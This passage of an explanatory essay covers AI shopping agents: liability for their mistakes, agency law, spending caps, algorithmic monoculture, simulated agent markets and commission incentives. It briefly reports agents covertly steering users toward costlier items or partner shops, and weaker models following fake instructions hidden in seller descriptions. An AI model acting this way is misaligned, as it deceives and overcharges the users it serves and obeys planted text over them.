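Someone suing for negligence might argue that the maker should have added an approval step for large purchases. Strict product liability is a poorer fit because it mainly concerns dangerous products, and overpaying for a candle causes no injury. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product, but its compensation covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not unwanted purchases.

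Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI itself caused the harm. This doesn't settle whether the maker or the user should pay, because the rule applies to both.

When a loss is small, its size is a bigger obstacle to recovering the money than the law is, because few people will hire a lawyer over $100. Most online services also require customers to settle disputes through private arbitration and forbid them from suing as a group. Experts at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims.

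### What agency law can supply

The common law of agency has dealt with similar disputes between people for centuries. Kolt argues that economics helps identify the problems of delegation, while agency law offers principles for handling them. One of Kolt's examples is an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are allowed, when the agent should report back, whether it can pass work to another agent, or who is liable for any harm.

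Agency law requires a human agent to stay within the authority they were given, act loyally and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, an estate agent who works for a buyer but takes money from someone else has to tell the buyer and, in most American states, needs the buyer's consent to continue.

These duties may not carry over to software. The standard legal definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires both sides to consent, and it is hard to see how a program could. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear whether AI tools count as legal agents. If they don't, an AI tool that secretly steers users towards shops that pay its maker might not breach any duty of loyalty, though a regulator could still treat the secrecy as deceptive.

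The user may get the burdens of agency law without its protections. If an agent with a $50 limit spends $140, the shop can rely on the agent's apparent authority to enforce the purchase. An employer could demand the extra $90 from a human assistant who did this, but the user can't demand it from a program. Kolt concludes that agents need new legal and technical infrastructure, including ways to make their activity visible and rules on who is liable.

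### Where should the loss fall?

Economists who study accidents usually start from the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. A precaution is worth taking if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of a mistake × loss from the mistake

Suppose an agent handles a million purchases a month, and its model's defaults leave the user $20 worse off in 1 percent of them. Users then lose $200,000 a month. If the maker could halve these mistakes for $50,000 a month, it should, because users would save $100,000.

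But the maker has little reason to spend the money if users bear the losses, especially when users don't notice them. A user who makes ten purchases a month loses only $2 on average. If checking a purchase takes $1 worth of the user's time and attention, checking all ten takes $10 worth, so it makes sense for the user not to check. If the maker had to compensate users, it would spend $50,000 to save itself $100,000.

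If an agent makes a mistake because the user's instructions left out something only the user knows, the user should bear the loss. Suppose the agent orders a lily-scented candle for Priya, who can't stand lilies. The maker can't train a model to know that about her, but the user could have typed it in about five seconds, which is worth 4 cents at $30 an hour.

By the same principle, other mistakes belong with other parties:

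| Cause of the wrong order | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The model favours expensive gifts when no price is given | The agent's maker |
| The harness loses an instruction the user gave | The agent's maker |
| The user leaves out a fact that only they know | The user |
| The shop's listing is misleading | The shop |
| A thief steals card details from a company | The company that stored them |

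The gift box is a harder case. The user's request was vague, and the model made a poor choice. Either adding "under $50" to the request or a default of asking before spending more than $100 on a candle would have prevented the mistake. A court could divide the loss, as many do after accidents in which both sides were careless. In a dispute over $100, that would cost more than it is worth, so a simple rule would probably work better, such as making the maker pay when an agent breaks a recorded limit and the user pay when there was none. But this rule leaves users with the losses from bad defaults, which makers can prevent more cheaply than users can.

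### Higher prices and careless users

The usual objection to making companies pay is that they will raise their prices. In the example, refunding every mistake would add 20 cents to the average purchase. Users already lose that amount without knowing it, so the refunds alone would only spread the loss more evenly. But if each of the 10,000 claims also costs $15 to process, that adds $150,000 a month, almost as much as the mistakes themselves.

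Making the maker liable could also make users careless. A user who knows that the maker will pay has less reason to mention a budget. Some users will claim that the agent misunderstood them when they have changed their minds, and the maker can't easily tell the difference because nobody wrote down what the user wanted. Careful users would then pay for careless ones. Insurers deal with this by having the customer pay part of each loss, and an agent's maker could have the user pay, say, the first $10.

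Makers might also protect themselves by having agents ask permission for everything, which would take away much of the point of delegating.

The history of payment cards suggests these costs can be worth bearing. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 act with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. The card networks later added their own protections, funded by merchant fees. Companies that want people to trust agents with money have a similar reason to cover some of the agents' mistakes, as American Express has begun to do.

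There is little agreement on how to reform liability for agents' mistakes. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, called the present allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient". Only a small minority at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium wanted new legislation. One suggestion was to license agents' makers and require them to post a bond that could cover users' losses. This would burden small companies, since comparable licences for money transfer businesses can take upwards of $1 million and two years to obtain across the United States. Another suggestion was to ban shops from paying agents' makers to steer purchases, which would address disloyalty but not honest mistakes.

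### Spending caps

Until the law is clearer, a spending cap on the agent is the user's most reliable protection, because it limits the loss no matter who is liable. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that Visa is building spending limits and approval controls into its payment systems for agents. A cap enforced by the payment system holds even if the model misreads an instruction or the harness loses it.

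It matters what the cap applies to. Walmart's planned limits of $50, $100 or $200 sound modest, but if a limit applies to each purchase, then

largest possible loss = limit per purchase × purchases before the user notices

An agent that makes five mistaken $50 purchases a day for three days costs the user $750. Kiplinger reports a security executive's advice to give the agent a separate account with a limited balance. If that account holds $200 and can't be overdrawn, the agent's purchases can't cost the user more than $200.

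A spending cap is also good evidence that a purchase above it wasn't authorised, but it makes a bad purchase below it look authorised. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* therefore recommends keeping the instructions given to the agent as well as the limits and approvals. With a $50 cap on the card, the $140 payment would have failed and the user would have lost no money, though they might not have had a present ready by Thursday.

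## What changes when many people rely on the same few models?

A spending cap limits what one user can lose, but it doesn't affect which candle the agent picks. If one model picks for millions of people, its defaults also affect people who don't use it, such as a seller whose candles it never chooses or someone who wanted the restaurant table an agent just booked. Agents still place well under one percent of online orders, so most of these effects haven't happened yet. The evidence for them comes mainly from theory and simulated markets.

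The market for agents is already fairly concentrated. Based on Forter's shares for late November, two random agentic orders would have about a 35 percent chance of coming from the same company's agent (0.53² for Muse + 0.19² for Grok + 0.18² for ChatGPT + 0.06² for Instinct).

### Three buyers and one lamp

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a tool can be better for each person who uses it and still leave everyone worse off when they all use it. The paper is about companies hiring from the same pool of applicants, but its argument applies to anything scarce.

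Suppose someone lists a second-hand lamp for $100 less than it is worth, among hundreds of ordinary listings, and three people are looking. A person searching unaided has a 40 percent chance of spotting it. An agent has a 70 percent chance, but all the agents run on the same model, so either they all spot the lamp or they all miss it. If several buyers spot it, each is equally likely to be the one who buys it.

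| Who uses the agent | Chance that a given buyer gets the lamp | Chance that anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26% | 78% |
| Only this buyer | 46% | 89% |
| Only the other two | 21% | 82% |
| All three | 23% | 70% |

Each buyer does better with the agent whatever the others do, so all three will use it. Each then has a 23 percent chance of getting the lamp, down from 26 percent before anyone had an agent. The seller loses too, because the lamp goes unnoticed 30 percent of the time, up from 22 percent.

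The agents make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, at least one buyer would find the lamp 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.3³), and all three would be better off than when they searched unaided.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model is more general. Every item has a true value that nobody can see, and each of two buyers relies on either a private ranking or a shared, more accurate one. They choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked item left. The paradox arises under two conditions:

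- When two independent rankings disagree about first place, the item that a ranking puts first is better on average than the one it puts second.
- The later buyer does better if the earlier one used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the two buyers' private judgement is, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both will choose to use, even though both would do better if neither used it.

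Restaurant tables and appointments are scarce in the same way. If a model defaults to one Italian restaurant at half past twelve, its users' agents will all request the same few tables. The restaurant still fills those tables, so the loss is mostly failed booking attempts, and an agent can try the next place in seconds. Buyers of factory-made candles hardly compete, because the candles rarely sell out.

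### How large is the loss?

Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples suggest that the loss from sharing a ranking is small. In a case with three companies and four applicants, each company gets an average value of 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 with its own. In another case, the total is about 4 percent lower with the shared ranking. The loss disappears if choices follow a formula with the same form as the logit model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to agents' purchases. But that result requires each item's score to reflect its true value, and an item's place in the top row of a page doesn't indicate its value.

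*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) proves that when each buyer picks a source of advice selfishly, the buyers together still get at least half of the best possible total value, however many buyers and sources there are.

The proof compares the selfish outcome with the best one. If earlier buyers in the selfish outcome have already taken items that make up at least half of the best outcome's value, then buyers already hold that value. Otherwise, more than half of it is still available when each buyer's turn comes, and buyers could get it by switching to the source they would use in the best outcome. Since none of them gains by switching, they must already be getting at least half of the best outcome's value.

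The limit applies only if the advice is at least as likely to put any two items in the right order as in the wrong one. If the advice falls far enough short of this condition, the loss has no limit. Ordinary errors usually meet the condition. A position effect may violate it, because a shop that shows everyone the same page can lead the model to rank a worse product above a better one for every user.

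In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the critics have overstated the problem. People make correlated mistakes too, since they share a culture and read the same things. One shared algorithm could also combine many independent judgements. In simulations with 1,000 job applicants, an algorithm of this kind made the best choices, separate judgements did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse.

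The objection they find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop trying new things. All three models in Allouah and colleagues' shop preferred products with more reviews. A new candle has no reviews, so agents pass it over and it never gets any. A model could deliberately choose unfamiliar products sometimes, but each user would then risk a bad purchase mostly for the benefit of later buyers.

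### Cheaper searching, comparing and haggling

The hopeful case starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using markets shape how people organise business. Those costs include finding out prices, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to make much of this work very cheap.

An agent can ask for dozens of quotes at once, which makes some errands worthwhile that nobody would otherwise bother with. It can also haggle without getting impatient. In one example, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. Companies would find it harder to profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract. If agents consistently bought the better product, manufacturers would have more reason to make it.

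The models in Allouah and colleagues' shop were less likely to choose sponsored products, but they strongly favoured products with a badge that the researchers had assigned at random. This weakens one step in the argument, Shahidi and colleagues' expectation that rational agents will be largely immune to nudges and to advertising that carries no information.

The economists also describe how cheap agents could make markets worse. When applying for a job takes almost no effort or money, employers get too many applications and have more trouble finding the right person. Restaurants could have a similar problem if each agent books five tables and cancels four. One remedy is to charge for access. Cloudflare, an internet company, now lets websites charge automated programs to read their pages.

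Shops may also respond by making prices harder to compare, for example by moving part of the cost into fees that appear late. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Shops could also set personal prices. If an agent reveals that its user would pay $60 for a present, the shop may charge $58 for a $40 candle, so a good agent sometimes has to withhold how much its user is willing to pay.

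Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare open. One of them works at Amazon, which has a large stake in the answer.

### A market made of agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how agents trade with one another. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Customers wanted things like a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. Their agents searched, sent messages, received offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase as

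utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the usual price. If a meal usually costs $12, buying it for $11 at a suitable restaurant scores 24 − 11 = 13. At a restaurant without the required outdoor seating, the same purchase scores 0 − 11 = −11.

When the agents started from the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With ordinary search, they and the other leading models still did better than simply choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

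When the search returned 100 results instead of 3, customers' total utility fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better. Shahidi and colleagues' hopes depend partly on agents being able to weigh every option, which these agents couldn't do.

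The order in which offers arrived had an even larger effect. Agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the mildest case they report is 60 against 13 percent. These rates don't measure how much customers lost, since a customer who takes the first of several equal offers loses nothing. But businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food. The harness could probably remove much of the effect by holding all offers until a deadline and then shuffling them.

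The models are from 2025. Neither agents nor businesses could learn from earlier rounds, whereas a real customer would eventually complain if their agent kept choosing poor restaurants.

### When one person's agent helps another

In the lamp example, one buyer's gain is another's loss. Trade can leave both sides better off, and then a shared model may help everyone. *Choose Your Agent* tested this with groups of three people who traded coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody could see the others' values. Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model:

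- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change.
- A coach commented on the move the player had planned.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

| Help on offer | Share of the possible gains that groups achieved | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% (from an earlier experiment) | 21% |
| Adviser | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
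| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

Players could ignore the help on any turn. About half of the delegate's benefit seemed to go to people who never used it to make an offer. Delegates proposed larger, less even trades that were good for both sides, whereas people tended to propose cautious one-for-one swaps. Players changed about 30 percent of the adviser's suggested offers, which may have removed some of the best ones.

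The evidence is suggestive at best. Neither the delegate's advantage nor the benefit to non-users remains statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The game also gave the agent the exact value of every chip, while a user's agent has to guess what Priya's candle is worth.

### Who pays for the agent?

So far, the agents have worked only for their users, but their makers also need to earn money. Muse is free for ordinary use, and International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* reports that Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta expects to profit by "taking a small fee from transactions". Another Meta executive said the company might also take a fee when Muse saves a user money. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* reports that the shop would pay the transaction fee, that heavy users already pay $20 or $100 a month, and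 that Meta says Muse carries no advertising.

Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps bring in several hundred dollars a year per American user, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. To raise $300 per user from a 2 percent commission, for example, Meta would need each user to buy $15,000 worth of goods and services a year through Muse. With a 5 percent commission, it would need $6,000. If people spend less, Meta will have to rely on subscriptions, higher commissions or adverts. Nobody knows yet how well commissions will work. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* notes that few companies have tested them and that OpenAI shut down its own Instant Checkout.

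The kind of fee matters more to users than its size:

| Fee | What would earn the maker more |
|---|---|
| The same fixed sum on every purchase | More purchases, of anything |
| A percentage of the price | More expensive products |
| A percentage, but only from partner shops | Partner shops' products |
| A share of what the user saves | Cheaper products, or an exaggerated "usual price" |

Suppose an agent scores each candle by its benefit to the user plus a weight w times the fee. One candle leaves the user $10.00 better off and earns no fee. Another leaves the user $9.90 better off and earns the agent's maker $2.25. The agent picks the second whenever w is above 0.045, so even a small weight on the fee can change the choice. Over a million such purchases, users would lose $100,000 and the maker would collect $2.25 million. The seller of the first candle would lose every sale, though no user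 would notice the ten cents.

A preference for partner shops could come from the operator's instructions, which would leave a written record. But if the maker rewarded the model in training for completed purchases, and purchases went through more smoothly at partner shops, the model could learn to favour those shops without anyone deciding that it should.

### Steering found and steering feared

An experiment by Zac and Gal comes closest to testing such an incentive. In it, 265 people each bought a piece of clothing on Amazon with a budget of 15 euros, and could keep what they didn't spend. One group used ordinary search, one had help from ChatGPT, one had help from Gemini, and the fourth had help from a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget.

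People who used that version spent over a euro more on average than those who used ordinary search, and the clothes were rated no higher. They didn't notice the steering. The ordinary chatbots also raised spending, though by less, without being instructed to. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to chatbots' tendency to suggest products from established brands, while Amazon's search favours best sellers. A default can therefore cost users money even when nobody set it up to make a profit.

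The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people, but not that any company's chatbot does so for profit. It tested only advice, since people made the final choice themselves. Customer ratings are also a crude measure of a T-shirt's quality. The other documented cases of steering are milder or are caused by sellers. Models tend to recommend their own makers' programming tools. In the simulated market, some weaker models sent all their payments to businesses that had hidden fake instructions in their descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts.

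People worry that a shopping agent will rank products by what they earn its maker, but nobody seems to have tested a commercial agent that takes a cut of what it buys. Marketers do want to pay for placement, though. The head of one marketing agency told Digiday that advertising to become the brand Muse picks "would be critical to get business".

### Shops that shut agents out

An agent can't choose products from a shop that blocks it. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after asking Meta to keep it off the site (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon's rules require agents to identify themselves, which Muse didn't do. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace* adds that Amazon objected to an undisclosed third party accessing customers' accounts. Meta, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon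 bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, says Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

Amazon has commercial reasons too. It earned $20 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, and Digiday notes that this business could suffer if agents browse for people and fewer people see the adverts. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent supplied by a platform a "bowling-shoe" agent, because customers borrow it at the door. Such an agent works smoothly on the platform but may favour the platform and won't look elsewhere.

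The law is unsettled. Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser and won a temporary order in March 2026, but an appeals court paused it about a week later. Digital Trends reports that a later ruling weakened Amazon's argument under federal anti-hacking law, though according to SC Media, the ruling doesn't stop Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms. The dispute may not last, since Amazon's chief executive expects to work with outside agents eventually, according to eMarketer.

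For the user, a block has much the same effect as a biased ranking. If the best candle for Priya is on Amazon, Muse will recommend another one, and the user may never learn why. Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and other large retailers have agreed to work with Muse, so their products have an advantage even if the model is neutral.

### Who would gain and who would lose?

Large sellers start with an advantage because they have familiar brands, thousands of reviews, agreements with agents' makers and software that answers in a second. A restaurant owner who replies to messages after the lunch rush would have come last in Bansal and colleagues' market.

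Small sellers could still gain from easier search. An agent that checks many sites can find a candle maker whose website no person would have reached, and shops' names made little difference to most of the models that Khan and colleagues tested. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery but not through Amazon, found that the company's agent had copied her listings and was placing orders for its customers. She welcomed the sales until people began to complain.

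How much power a model has over sellers depends on how much its users leave open. If u is the share of requests that leave the choice to the model, m the model's rate of picking a certain candle for those requests, and g the candle's share of the rest, then

share of agents' purchases = u × m + (1 − u) × g

With u at 70 percent, m at 40 and g at 5, the candle gets 29.5 percent of sales. If an update makes the model switch to a rival, as happened with lamps and toilet paper in Allouah and colleagues' shop, the candle's share drops to 1.5 percent. With u at 20 percent, it would drop from 12 percent to 4. The differences that Imas and colleagues found between people's agents therefore offer some protection against uniformity, but less for products like toilet paper, because few people will write detailed instructions for buying them.

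Those same differences are less welcome when they make some people pay more than others. A posted price is the same for everyone, so someone who is bad at giving instructions pays $40 for the candle like anybody else. If haggling becomes easy enough to replace posted prices, people who instruct their agents well will pay less than people who don't. People with a better model may also pay less, as in Anthropic's trading experiment. Users with common tastes can safely leave more to the defaults than users with unusual tastes, who would have to write more to get what they want. Sellers who cater to unusual tastes depend on those users writing more.
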